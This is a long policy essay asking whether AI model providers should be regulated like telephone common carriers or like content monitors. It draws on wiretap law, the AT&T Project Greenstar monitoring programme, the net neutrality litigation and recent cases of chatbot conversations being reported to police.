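# Should AI model providers be regulated as common carriers or as content monitors?

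## Common carriers, content monitors and what happens to an AI conversation

A common carrier is a business with a legal duty to serve anyone who asks, on reasonable and equal terms. Telephone companies are the usual modern example, and they generally don't interfere with what they carry. A content monitor inspects what its users send or receive in order to block messages, ban accounts or report people to the authorities, either by choice or because the law requires it. Lawmakers and scholars now ask which of these roles suits model providers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that run AI models on their own or rented computers and let others use them through an app or a programming interface.

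In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. She had been using the chatbot as a diary, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026). According to the arrest report, as summarised in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Claude's safety systems flagged the threats, a person reviewed them and law enforcement became involved, though Anthropic had not confirmed the case. Deputies arrested the woman at home, according to Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026).

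In June 2025, OpenAI suspended the account of a person who had talked with ChatGPT about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. In February 2026, that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it had found no evidence of imminent planning.

The law could require a company to ignore the content of such conversations, require it to report them, or leave the choice to the company. Under the first rule, the Florida woman would not have encountered deputies, and OpenAI could not have closed the Canadian account. Under the second, OpenAI would have had to call the police, though nobody can know what would have resulted. The third is roughly the American position today. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) notes that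 US law permits disclosure in an emergency without requiring it. The paper leaves open whether the relevant statute, which Congress wrote for email and similar services, applies directly to chatbots.

### Innkeepers, ferries and the duty to serve

Common carriage is much older than telecommunications. In 1348 the King's Bench, an English royal court, held a ferryman on the Humber liable after he overloaded his boat and a customer's mare died. Ray's *Off the Rails* makes clear that the ruling concerned careless work and imposed no duty to accept passengers. But the ruling opened a line of cases about people who offered a service to the public at large. Courts treated that offer as an implied promise by tailors, farriers, innkeepers and carriers to do their work with care.

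Some of these trades also promised to serve all comers. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that an innkeeper who hangs out a sign promises to take in everyone who travels that way, and owes damages if he turns a traveller away without good reason. In 1694 an English court held a carrier liable for refusing to carry goods. The judges' reasons were practical. In an 1835 case about an innkeeper who had refused a man arriving after midnight on a Sunday, the court said that travellers most need to be let in late at night. But the judge added that even this duty applied only if the traveller behaved properly. The rule did not cover a resort that took guests for a season by prior arrangement, because they could bargain in advance and would not be stranded on the road.

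A separate line of cases involved businesses that used powers only the state can give, such as a legal monopoly or the right to run tracks and wires across other people's land. Courts saw this as a bargain in which the company received the privilege and owed the public equal service in return. Railways fit both categories, since they carried people and goods for anyone and also needed the state's help to acquire land. Ray blames much of the later confusion on that overlap and on *Munn v. Illinois* (1876), in which the Supreme Court stretched the phrase "affected with a public interest" to cover nearly any property the public had an interest in using.

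Modern arguments for common carriage mostly claim either that a business holds itself out to everyone or that it has market power over something people cannot do without. *Uncommon Carriage* (Reid, 2024) explains the problems with using either as a test. The holding-out test is circular. A firm that serves everybody is a carrier and must not discriminate, but a firm that picks and chooses has not held itself out to everybody, so it is not a carrier and may keep picking and choosing. On that reading, the duty binds only firms that already comply with it. Two federal appeals courts have drawn opposite conclusions from social media platforms' terms of use. One judge treated identical terms for all users as evidence of a public offer, while the other court treated rules about forbidden content as evidence of individual choices about whom and what to publish. Chatbots would raise the same dispute,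 since nearly anyone may open an account and every account comes with a list of prohibited uses.

Market power is more useful as a reason to impose common-carrier duties than as a test of whether a firm is a common carrier. Reid grants that monopoly makes a compelling policy argument, but notes that courts have long treated transport firms without monopolies as carriers, while sweet makers and spectacle sellers in highly concentrated markets have never had to serve all comers. Ray would discard the market-power test altogether.

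Still, the AI debate has mostly settled on market power as the reason to treat model providers as common carriers. Three providers take nearly 90 per cent of the revenue from selling access to models through APIs, according to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders and want a ban on unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. But a high share of revenue does not show whether customers are captive. David Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, observes in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* that mobile networks also cost billions to build, yet several compete for the same customers. The case for compulsory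 service is weaker with three strong rivals than it was with the Bell System's monopoly.

### Who is a carrier, what must it do, and what does free speech allow?

Reid argues that much of the debate about common carriage goes wrong because people confuse three questions: which businesses count as carriers, what rules follow from that label, and how far the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, lets a government impose those rules on a given business.

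The United States long ago began classifying common carriers by statute rather than custom. Congress named railways in 1887, oil pipelines in 1906, and telegraph and telephone companies in 1910. A legislature could try to do the same for model providers without showing that they resemble traditional carriers such as ferries. This would help supporters of the idea, because model providers are hard to classify under Ray's historical tests. They move neither people nor goods, and their service does not obviously depend on a state monopoly or a right of way. Ray also objects on constitutional grounds that, if carriers have weaker speech rights than other firms, a legislature could strip a company of its rights merely by redefining "common carrier".

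The common carrier label also leaves open what a provider would have to do. American law has required telephone companies to connect calls without discrimination, cable companies to set aside some channels for local stations, and broadcasters to offer a chance of reply to people attacked on air, and it is unclear which of these a rule for chatbots would follow. A duty to sell accounts to everyone is easy to state. A duty to answer every question would be different, and so would a duty to answer without political slant. In *LLMs should be common carriers*, the blogger vrypan (2026) proposes one of the plainer versions, in which providers may charge what the market will bear, but a paying customer may use the output for any lawful purpose, including distillation (training a new model on an existing one's answers). Because the purpose must be lawful, even this generous version gives a customer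 no right to a model's help with a shooting. The proposal is about use of the output, so it does not settle whether the company may look at conversations.

Courts have treated free speech claims differently depending on the medium. Telephone and telegraph companies seldom claimed a right to discriminate between messages, Reid notes, because the claim was so weak. Newspapers did claim one, and the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced them to print replies. The Court also took cable operators' speech interest seriously, but still upheld their duty to carry local stations. For AI, TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a model's outputs are protected expression. It starts from the reader's right to receive information, since a model has no obvious human speaker. That right protects providers better against a law that bans certain answers than against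 one that makes them supply those answers. To resist a duty to serve, a provider would need to show that its model's refusals and style express the provider's own choices.

### From the prompt to the police

Whether anyone can monitor an AI conversation depends on where the model runs. With a hosted chatbot, the app sends the user's prompt over the internet to the provider's servers. Encryption protects the text from eavesdroppers on the way, but the servers decrypt it because in an ordinary service the model works on readable text. Software splits the text into small units and feeds them through the model's trained parameters, usually together with the earlier turns of the conversation. The model computes the reply one unit at a time, and the server sends it back. The provider's machines then hold both the prompt and the reply in a form that a program or an employee can read, and the provider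 may store them.

How long a provider keeps conversations varies. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as of February 2026. All five reserved the right for humans to read conversations, but only Gemini warned users of this in the chat window. One provider stored chats for 30 days, or for five years if the user agreed to let the company train on them. Chats that a reviewer had looked at could be kept for up to three years after the user deleted them, and safety scores could be kept for seven years. "Temporary" modes generally keep a conversation out of the visible history and out of training, but still allow the company to hold it briefly to check for abuse. Christakis worked from public documents and screens, so the findings describe what the companies allow themselves to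 do, which may be more than they actually do.

Cheon and colleagues divide the route from such a chat to a courtroom into five stages. In the conversation, the text serves only to produce a reply. At detection, an automated system (often a classifier, a program that scores text for signs of misuse) scans it for signs of danger. At review, an employee reads it and decides whether to tell anyone. At referral, some or all of the conversation goes to the police, perhaps with account details. Subsequent use covers what prosecutors and courts do with it, and by then the purpose has shifted from preventing harm to punishing somebody. Because each step looks small compared with the one before, Cheon and colleagues compare every stage with the original conversation.

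A chatbot consists of an application and an underlying model, and these often come from different companies. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) treats model developers and application deployers as separate targets for regulation, while noting that OpenAI, for example, is both. When a small firm builds a tutoring app on another company's model, the pupil's words typically pass through the small firm's systems and then the model provider's, and either could in principle inspect them.

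None of this applies to models that users download and run on their own computers. The prompt never leaves the computer, so there is no server where it could be inspected. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on sexual images made without consent and images of child abuse, draws the same contrast: providers of closed models can monitor use at the point of access, but a regulator tracking a downloaded model has to rely on indirect signs such as download counts and images that later appear online.

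### Whose words does the provider carry?

Communications law has two familiar categories for companies that handle other people's words. A conduit transmits messages without selecting or altering them. A host stores content at its users' request, as a social media platform does. A model provider resembles a host when it keeps a user's chat history, but it fits neither category well because its own system generates half of the conversation.

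The main difference Lawrence finds between telephones and generative AI is that telephone networks are "merely passive pipes", while an AI model produces content in response to the user's query. Someone who plans a robbery over the telephone gets advice from an accomplice, whereas a chatbot user who asks for the same advice gets it from the provider's product, if at all. Lawrence does think the two industries have a good deal in common. Both spend heavily on facilities and can then serve each extra user cheaply, and both reach the public through devices or applications that other firms can build. In both, the owner of the costly facilities may try to shut rivals out of the cheaper layer of devices or applications, as the Bell System did when it forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to its lines.

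The difference matters most for liability. It is hard to blame a telephone company for a sentence it neither wrote nor heard. The privacy group EPIC compares chatbots to chargers that start fires and airbags that fail, products whose makers are liable for the damage. That comparison fits cases in which the chatbot's reply caused the harm. It fits much less well when a user tells a chatbot his own plan and gets no help from it, which is closer to what the Florida arrest report describes.

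Lawrence also expects police work to change. Telephone companies respond to lawful demands for wiretaps, call logs and location data, and the three big American mobile operators together receive thousands of requests a day. With AI, he expects more effort to go into detecting malicious users and then blocking or watching them. Police who approach a telephone company already suspect someone, whereas the AI company would search by its own criteria and be the first to suspect a user. The comparison with telecoms is particularly weak here. Ramzanali (2026), in *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, told a Senate committee more generally that the lessons of telecoms history were "far from perfect analogs" for AI but still useful precedents.

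A good reply to Lawrence's objection is that it concerns only the machine's half of the exchange. The user's half is a person's own words, written in the expectation that few or no people will read them. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) compares prompts to letters, emails and search queries, and chat logs to the intimate details people once locked away in a handwritten diary. It concludes that police need a warrant to obtain them. The comparison is persuasive, and it isn't weakened because a machine writes the reply, just as a letter to a doctor is no less private because the doctor writes back. But EFF's constitutional argument applies when the government compels a company to hand over data. It does not by itself stop the company from reading the chats and volunteering them, which is how the Florida case reportedly began.

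Cheon and colleagues find that the analogy holds only in part. Like a therapy session, a chat can draw out dangerous thoughts, but no professional owes the user confidentiality. Like an online post, it is stored on a company's servers and monitored by automated systems, but the user did not write it for others to read. Email is the closest comparison, but an email has a human recipient. That difference may matter in court because some threat statutes presuppose that the threat reached another person or that another person could see it. It is unsettled whether words typed only to an AI qualify.

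### Five questions in place of one scale

The title question suggests a single line with carriers at one end and monitors at the other. The law has never been so tidy, and it is more useful to put the same five questions to every service:

1. Must the provider serve everyone?
2. May it read what users send and receive?
3. Must it read it? A law that demands inspection of all users' content, with no prior suspicion of anyone, creates a general monitoring duty.
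4. Must it report what it finds? A duty to report usually begins when the provider knows of the material. US online services already have one for apparent child sexual abuse material.
5. Is it liable for what its users do?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The proposal in *AI Neutrality* (2026), for example, would give model providers a carrier's duty to treat the outside businesses that build on their models neutrally. A statute adopting it could still allow providers to scan every prompt that came through those businesses' apps, require them to report credible threats of violence, and leave liability to the courts. Such a law would give grounds for complaint to a developer cut off for building a rival product, but not to a user cut off for describing an attack.

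## The telephone network, which must carry every call and may not listen

American telephone law separates the duty to serve from the rules on listening, and Congress wrote them in different decades. The Communications Act of 1934 dealt chiefly with service. Section 201 requires every common carrier in interstate or foreign communication to provide service on reasonable request, at just and reasonable charges. Section 202 forbids unjust or unreasonable discrimination in prices, practices or facilities, and undue preference for any person, class of persons or place. Carriers had to publish their prices in documents called tariffs and charge everyone those prices. The Act also created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to enforce these rules.

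The word "reasonable" gave companies some discretion. They could disconnect people who didn't pay and charge businesses more than households, but they could not refuse someone a line because of his opinions or give a favoured customer a secret discount. Most people had no other company to turn to. When the U.S. Department of Justice sued AT&T, the parent of the Bell System, in 1974, it noted that AT&T's subsidiaries supplied more than 80 per cent of the nation's telephones and helped handle more than 90 per cent of interstate calls.

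### From Olmstead to the Wiretap Act

A company can carry every call and still listen to all of them, so privacy needed separate rules, which the courts did not at first supply. In the 1920s federal agents tapped the telephones of Roy Olmstead, who ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle, by attaching wires to the lines outside his property. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, because the agents had not entered his premises or taken anything physical. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a tap invades the privacy of the people at both ends of the line, whatever they are talking about.

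The majority had remarked that Congress could protect telephone calls by statute, and six years later Congress did so in section 605 of the Communications Act. The section barred staff who handled messages from revealing them, except in the ordinary course of delivery or in answer to a subpoena or other lawful demand. It also barred anyone from intercepting a message and revealing it without the sender's permission. In 1937 the Supreme Court applied section 605 to federal agents and kept their wiretap evidence out of court. In *Lee v. Florida* (1968) it did the same to police in Orlando, who had recorded a suspect's calls over a shared line.

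By then the Court had also abandoned *Olmstead*. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had fixed a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth to record a man placing bets. The Court held that this was a search even though nothing had penetrated the booth. The justices reasoned that someone who shuts the door and pays for a call may assume he isn't speaking to the world at large.

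In 1968 Congress passed the Wiretap Act, which made it a crime for almost anyone to intercept a call on purpose, punishable by up to five years in prison. Police can listen if they obtain an order from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe that a particular person is involved in one of a list of serious crimes. The judge must also find that ordinary methods of investigation have failed, would probably fail or are too dangerous. An order lasts at most 30 days unless the judge renews it, and officers must try not to record irrelevant conversations.

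*Katz* restrained only the government, because the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't bind private companies. Statute determined what a telephone company was allowed to listen to on its own lines.

### What the company itself may hear

The Wiretap Act makes an exception for providers in section 2511(2)(a)(i) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, 2023). A provider's employee may intercept, disclose or use a communication in the normal course of work if this is "a necessary incident to the rendition of his service" or to protecting the provider's "rights or property". A technician who connects to a line to find a fault commits no crime by hearing a few words, and a fraud investigator may look into a line that someone seems to be using without paying.

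A proviso narrows the exception by barring companies that offer voice service to the public from using "service observing or random monitoring" except to check their equipment or the quality of their service. Service observing meant supervisors listening in on calls. In hearings published by the House Committee on Government Operations as *Telephone Monitoring Practices by Federal Agencies* (1974), the telephone workers' union told Congress that managers used the practice to discipline staff. The union had also come to worry about the subscribers on those calls.

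The court in *United States v. Christman* noted that the ban on random monitoring applied to common carriers and not to private telephone installations, such as a firm's own switchboard. The ban also covers only "wire" communication, which in the Act means communication containing a human voice. Providers of email and other text services can therefore use the exception without being subject to the ban. This matters for comparisons with chatbots because people mostly type to them, though it is unsettled whether the Act covers such chats at all.

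Call data get much weaker protection than speech. The U.S. Code (2011) defines "intercept" as acquiring the contents of a communication, and a separate clause lets a provider record that a call began or ended in order to guard against fraud or abuse. Under a provision added to the Act in 1986, a provider may, but doesn't have to, give the police the contents of a message if it obtained them inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime.

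### Project Greenstar

The largest known programme in which a phone company listened to calls began before the Wiretap Act and ended in about 1970. AT&T ran it to catch people who used blue boxes, devices that imitated the tones telephone exchanges used to signal to each other. Those tones travelled on the same circuit as the caller's voice, so a caller could send them too. He would dial a free number, such as directory information in another city, and play a tone that gave him control of the long-distance line. He could then call anywhere, while the billing equipment recorded only the free call.

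AT&T responded with a secret program called Project Greenstar. Its equipment, attached to the exchanges, compared the signals the network had generated with the tones on the line, and it recorded some of the calls. Phil Lapsley, author of the telephone-hacking history *Exploding the Phone*, estimates that the project tapped some 33 million calls and recorded 1.5 million, according to the book's website (Lapsley, in *News, Updates, and Events*).

 

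According to The Verge Today's *What todays hackers owe phone phreaks*, the project began in 1962 and stayed secret even while prosecutors were bringing cases.

In early 1975, the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* reported that AT&T had monitored long-distance calls and sent 1.5 million recordings to New York for study. According to Ultimate70s' *Sunday February 2, 1975* (1975), a digest of that day's *New York Times*, AT&T admitted monitoring millions of calls between 1965 and 1970. The company's spokesman said he could not confirm the number of recordings, but he put the fraudulent calls found over the five years at about 500. "I don't think we did anything illegal," he added. Within days, a House subcommittee opened hearings on surveillance.

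If the newspaper's figure and the spokesman's are both right, AT&T recorded about 3,000 calls for every fraudulent one it found. By Lapsley's total, it tapped 66,000 calls for every fraudulent one. These are rough numbers from different sources, and the company may have counted only frauds it was sure of. But nearly all of the people on the tapes had apparently not defrauded the company.

Greenstar is the closest telephone precedent for the way AI companies look for misuse. A machine checked a large volume of calls without targeting anyone in particular, kept a small part of them, and passed that part to people who decided what to do. AT&T was looking for theft of its own service, whereas AI companies also look for danger to others. After 1968 the programme was also hard to reconcile with the ban on random monitoring. AT&T could argue that checking for tones is not the same as listening and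 that fraud control protects its property. Those arguments are a much weaker defence for recording the conversations of people it had no reason to suspect.

### The company's tapes in court

The best-known court cases concerned taps on individual customers. In *Bubis v. United States* (Ninth Circuit, 1967), a telephone company in Los Angeles noticed long calls from Alvin Bubis's number to information operators around the country. In December 1965 it attached a recorder to his line and taped nearly all his calls for three months. A company agent then told federal prosecutors that some of the conversations "sounded like gambling", and a court convicted Bubis of sending betting information across state lines.

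The appeal judges accepted that a customer who appears to be cheating the company in effect consents to as much monitoring as the company needs to investigate. But the company had its proof within three days. The judges found the remaining three months of monitoring unreasonable and threw out the conviction, although they recognised that a guilty man would go free. In a footnote, they also doubted that even a short recording would have justified the report to prosecutors. Telling prosecutors about the gambling did nothing to recover unpaid charges or to stop Bubis making free calls.

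Kenneth Hanna also used a blue box, and the company recorded his calls for about three weeks and informed the FBI. The tapes showed that he and another man were taking bets. The Fifth Circuit let the evidence stand, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case. Justices Abe Fortas and William Douglas dissented from that refusal in *Hanna v. U.S.* (1969) and pointed to the contrary result in *Bubis*. One of the appeal judges in *Kenneth Herbert Hanna and Nathan Modell v. United States* traced the problem to automatic billing. In 1934 an operator had to come on the line to bill a long-distance call. Automatic billing gave callers more privacy but made it easier to cheat the company.

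The courts treated the 1968 exception as a continuation of these earlier cases. According to *United States v. Shah*, those cases required a company to have reasonable grounds for suspicion before it monitored a customer. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Clegg* (1975), for example, a security supervisor at Southwestern Bell received a tip from a former employee of Michael Clegg. He attached a device to Clegg's lines that printed the time and number of every outgoing call but recorded no speech. The device detected more than two hundred blue-box calls in about four months. To identify the caller, the supervisor also recorded the ringing and opening greetings of fifteen to twenty calls.

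The court upheld the conviction. It held that a phone company needs some reason to suspect a particular subscriber, but not the probable cause required of police. Four months of monitoring was acceptable here because the company had heard so little of what Clegg said, and because an early arrest might have warned other blue-box users. The judges also noted that carriers have a duty to bill everyone for long-distance calls, and this duty of equal service gave the company a reason to monitor its customers.

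*Clegg* also shows when a company's search becomes the government's. The FBI knew that Southwestern Bell was logging the calls but did not know it would record any voices. If the agents had known in advance and gone along with a search they could not lawfully make themselves, the Fourth Amendment would have applied. A provider that works closely with the police on what to look for therefore risks losing its status as a private searcher.

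Telephone companies could use call data for much of what Greenstar had done with recordings. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints testimony to the National Wiretap Commission, a federal body that reviewed the 1968 Act. In Las Vegas in 1973, Central Telephone looked through computer printouts for improbable calls, such as half an hour on an airline's free information line. In six months it gave the FBI about 32 telephone numbers. The FBI used subpoenas to get the customers' names, obtained search warrants, and waited nearby until the company reported that a box was in use.

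Five of these investigations led to indictments. Prosecutors declined to pursue seven others, including one against a man who had built a clumsy box so his wife could call her mother in Miami once a week. Some searches found no device, so this more restrained method also had false positives, some of which sent agents into innocent people's homes. AT&T's lawyer told the commission that brief voice recordings were still sometimes necessary, because in a large office or household the call data could not show who was on the telephone.

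Call data can also be sensitive, because a list of the numbers a reporter has called may reveal a source even if nobody listens to the calls. In 1974 AT&T answered government subpoenas by handing over records of calls from the Washington offices of at least four news organisations, without telling the journalists, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Govt subpoenas telephone records*.

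### Wiretaps, gambling lines and robocalls

Carriers must also help the authorities and refuse some traffic. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires a carrier to build its network so that it can isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to the police, along with data on who called whom. Congress passed the law because digital exchanges and mobile phones were making calls harder to tap by the old methods. The police need a court order or other lawful authority to use this capability. A carrier need not decrypt customers' encrypted messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it.

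Lawrence concludes from this history that a market with several competing companies can still support a thorough system of police access if Congress sets out what officers may request and both sides pay for the staff and equipment. But the capability creates its own danger. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several telecommunications companies, stolen call records and copied some of the information the companies had gathered under court orders.

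Under section 1084(d) of title 18, enacted in 1961, a carrier must cut off a line if a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that someone is using the line to send or receive illegal betting information between states. The carrier must first give the customer reasonable notice, but it doesn't have to listen to any calls or check whether the agency is right, and it isn't liable for damages for complying. The agency doesn't need a court order, though the customer can go to court to keep the line or get it back.

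Carriers help detect robocalls. The FCC long treated call blocking as an unreasonable practice under section 201, but the policy changed after cheap internet calling let swindlers place millions of automated calls from false numbers. Under the TRACED Act of 2019, the FCC requires carriers to authenticate caller ID on the internet-based parts of their networks. The carrier where a call starts uses a digital signature to indicate how sure it is that the caller may use the number shown, and the receiving carrier checks the signature.

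Carriers may block calls that reasonable analysis marks as probably unwanted, so long as customers can opt out. They must refuse traffic sent directly by companies missing from the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, and must act against illegal traffic when the FCC notifies them of it. Since December 2025, every carrier along a call's path has also had to block calls that claim to come from numbers on a do-not-originate list, such as numbers that nobody uses for outgoing calls. None of these rules requires carriers to get a court order or listen to calls. Carriers work from numbers, signatures and calling patterns, and they must give callers a way to contest mistakes.

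Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, a political consultant arranged robocalls that used AI to imitate President Biden's voice. Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls onto the network with the highest level of authentication, agreed to pay the FCC $1 million. Lingo was at fault for vouching for a false caller ID number, and would have been even if the recording had been harmless.

Text messages are regulated differently from voice calls, even when the same company carries both. The FCC classified texting as an information service in 2018, citing the fight against spam as a main reason. Information services are exempt from the common-carrier duties in sections 201 and 202, so mobile companies can filter texts in ways that would be unlawful for voice calls.

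### Would the telephone rule suit AI conversations?

The first argument for treating AI chats like telephone calls is confidentiality, which is also the point of EFF's comparison between prompts and letters. Criminals have used telephones for more than a century, but Congress chose not to make the companies listen for them and left the police to find a suspect and persuade a judge. Greenstar adds the practical argument that searching everyone's conversations for something rare will collect a great deal of innocent talk.

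The telephone rule would severely restrict AI companies. A provider could investigate an account suspected of using stolen payment cards, and it could sample conversations to check that the service worked. An engineer who came across a threat while fixing a fault could report it. But the provider could not run a classifier over everybody's chats to look for violence, and threats found that way would hardly count as inadvertent discoveries. Claude's safety systems reportedly flagged the threats in the Florida case, so under this rule Anthropic probably would not have alerted the sheriff.

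That points to a weakness in relying on warrants alone, because police need some other reason to suspect a person before they can ask for one. With telephones, that reason often comes from somebody who knows the caller, as it did in *Clegg*, and the person at the other end of the line can always go to the police. When someone confides only in a chatbot, there may be no human witness to do so.

The main objection to the comparison is that an AI model can give its user expert help, which a telephone cannot. Lawrence names instructions for making weapons as a prominent worry about AI. This risk is a strong reason to let providers control what their models answer, but a weaker reason to let them report users, because a model can refuse a request without an employee reading it or anyone calling the police.

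Refusals can fail when a user splits a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless. A provider can detect this only by comparing conversations, which the ban on random monitoring would prevent. Where a model's expertise could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, the objection therefore justifies more inspection than telephone companies may carry out. It is a much weaker justification for searching the chats of people who describe their anger and ask for no help.

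### The five answers for the telephone

1. **Must the provider serve everyone?** Yes, on reasonable request and without unjust discrimination. Customers must pay, and the gambling and robocall rules require carriers to refuse some traffic.
2. **May it read content?** Only as far as it needs to in order to run the service or protect its rights and property. Random listening is lawful only for mechanical and quality checks.
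3. **Must it read content?** No. It must give the police the technical means to listen when they have lawful authority.
4. **Must it report what it finds?** Not what it overhears in a call. It may pass on evidence of a crime that it obtained inadvertently.
5. **Is it liable for what users do?** Generally not. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974), a man had used leased telephone equipment to play defamatory recordings to anyone who rang, and the company left the lines connected after the victim complained. New York's highest court held that the company had not published the recordings and owed the victim nothing.

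## Internet access providers and the fight over net neutrality

Comcast, AT&T and Verizon sell internet access over networks that also carry telephone calls, but for most of the past thirty years American law has not treated internet access as common carriage. Supporters of net neutrality want access providers to have some of a common carrier's duties anyway. Net neutrality rules usually bar a provider from blocking lawful websites and apps, slowing them down on purpose (throttling), or selling faster delivery to some of them (paid priority).

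The campaign's best-known example came in 2007, when customers found that Comcast was disrupting BitTorrent, a program for sharing large files, by sending each computer a forged message that the other had ended the connection. The FCC ruled against Comcast in 2008, but two years later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the agency had not shown it had the legal power to do so. The FCC then wrote general rules, but in 2014 the same court struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination, holding that the FCC cannot impose a common carrier's duties on companies it does not classify as common carriers.

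### Two definitions from 1996

From then on, net neutrality depended on which of two definitions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 applied to internet access. The Act defines telecommunications as transmitting information the user has chosen "between or among points specified by the user" and "without change in the form or content". A company that sells this to the public offers a telecommunications service, and is a common carrier to that extent. A company is not a common carrier for providing an information service, which offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing, or making available information ...".

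In 2002 the FCC decided that cable internet was an information service. Brand X, a small internet provider in California, challenged the decision, and in 2005 the Supreme Court upheld it 6–3. The majority relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that a cable company that sells internet access offers transmission, just as a pizzeria that brings pizza to your door offers delivery.

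Because the Court had called the statute unclear, the FCC was free to change its interpretation. In 2015, under President Obama, it reclassified internet access as a telecommunications service and banned blocking, throttling and paid priority. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in 2016. In December 2017, under President Trump, the FCC voted to undo the reclassification. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of that decision in 2019 but struck down a clause that would have stopped states from writing their own rules. In April 2024, under President Biden, the FCC revived the 2015 approach. Two months later the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves.

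Three judges on the federal appeals court in Cincinnati struck down the 2024 order on 2 January 2025. Their opinion, the Sixth Circuit's *In re* (2025), rests on the phrase "offering of a capability". The judges reasoned that a company offers an information service if it lets customers do one of the things on the statutory list, even if it doesn't generate or process any information itself. An access provider lets a customer retrieve a film from Netflix's servers, so it qualifies. The judges found support elsewhere in the 1996 Act, where Congress praised the internet for growing with little regulation and described an information service as something that can provide "access to the Internet". They also noted that in 1980 the FCC had separated "basic" services such as telephone calls from "enhanced" ones that involved computer processing, and that Congress carried that distinction into the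 Act.

The FCC replied that this reading would cover telephone service too, since someone who calls a friend or an airline also retrieves information. The judges answered that the Act uses "information" to mean knowledge in recorded form, such as data on a computer. In a call, the speakers create the words as they talk, and the phone company only transmits them. That answer is less convincing for a video call, where broadband does what a telephone line does. But the court needed broadband to offer only one capability on the list, and retrieving stored files was enough.

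### Net neutrality after the ruling

The full appeals court refused to rehear the case on 11 March 2025, according to Law360's *In re* (2025). In July the FCC removed the invalidated rules from its regulations without asking for public comment. Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025) reports that in August four advocacy groups that had defended the rules announced they would not appeal to the Supreme Court. Free Press, one of the four, thought the ruling was badly mistaken but feared that an appeal would produce a worse outcome.

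That left net neutrality regulation to the states. California, Washington and New York had adopted their own measures, and the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains why the FCC probably cannot override them. Federal appeals courts have held that an agency without the power to regulate a field cannot stop states from regulating it. Access providers therefore became exposed to state rules when they won the argument that they are not federal carriers.

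When California's net neutrality law became enforceable, AT&T and Verizon stopped exempting their own video apps from customers' data limits, according to van Schewick's *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (2026). She also recalls that in 2018 Verizon severely slowed the connection of Santa Clara County firefighters during a huge wildfire and told them to buy a more expensive plan. That episode is weaker evidence for net neutrality in the strict sense, because Verizon was enforcing a data plan's terms, not singling out an app or website. California addressed it in a separate law on emergency services.

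The federal government has since found another way to pressure the state. In August 2026 it awarded California $1.42 billion to connect about 270,000 homes and businesses, under terms that include a clause called Condition 50. Van Schewick explains that by signing, the state would agree not to enforce its net neutrality, affordability and public-safety rules for 14 years against any access provider that takes the money, for services anywhere in California. Five large national companies are due to receive about 69 per cent of the funds. Johnson (2026) reports in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* that the state accepted the award in November but contested the condition. Neenan (2026) reports in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that the federal agency in charge was not persuaded.

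### Which definition fits a hosted AI model?

When a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, the user chooses the words of the request, but the request goes no further than the provider's servers, and the reply is new text. This is hardly transmission without change in form or content. The definition of an information service fits far better. A hosted model generates text, transforms it when it translates, processes a spreadsheet, retrieves web pages if it has a search tool, and stores the conversation. On the Sixth Circuit's reading, any one of these functions would be enough to make it an information service.

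The FCC's 2024 order supports the same conclusion. The FCC wanted as much of the internet as possible to count as carriage, but it still listed "machine learning capabilities" among the information services that websites and apps offer. The Sixth Circuit quoted the passage and noted that everyone agreed with it. The judges also remarked that computers do not "generate" ideas or thoughts as such, which a lawyer could cite to argue for a different result. But by generating information the court meant putting knowledge into recorded form, and a chatbot's written reply is plainly recorded.

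Splitting an AI service in two, as Scalia's pizzeria analogy might suggest, doesn't make part of it a common carrier either. Someone could argue that the finished chatbot is an information service, while the raw model access that developers buy through a programming interface is a kind of transmission. But like a chatbot user, the developer sends text and gets different text back, and he is paying for the computing that produces it. Some other company usually supplies the line that carries the data.

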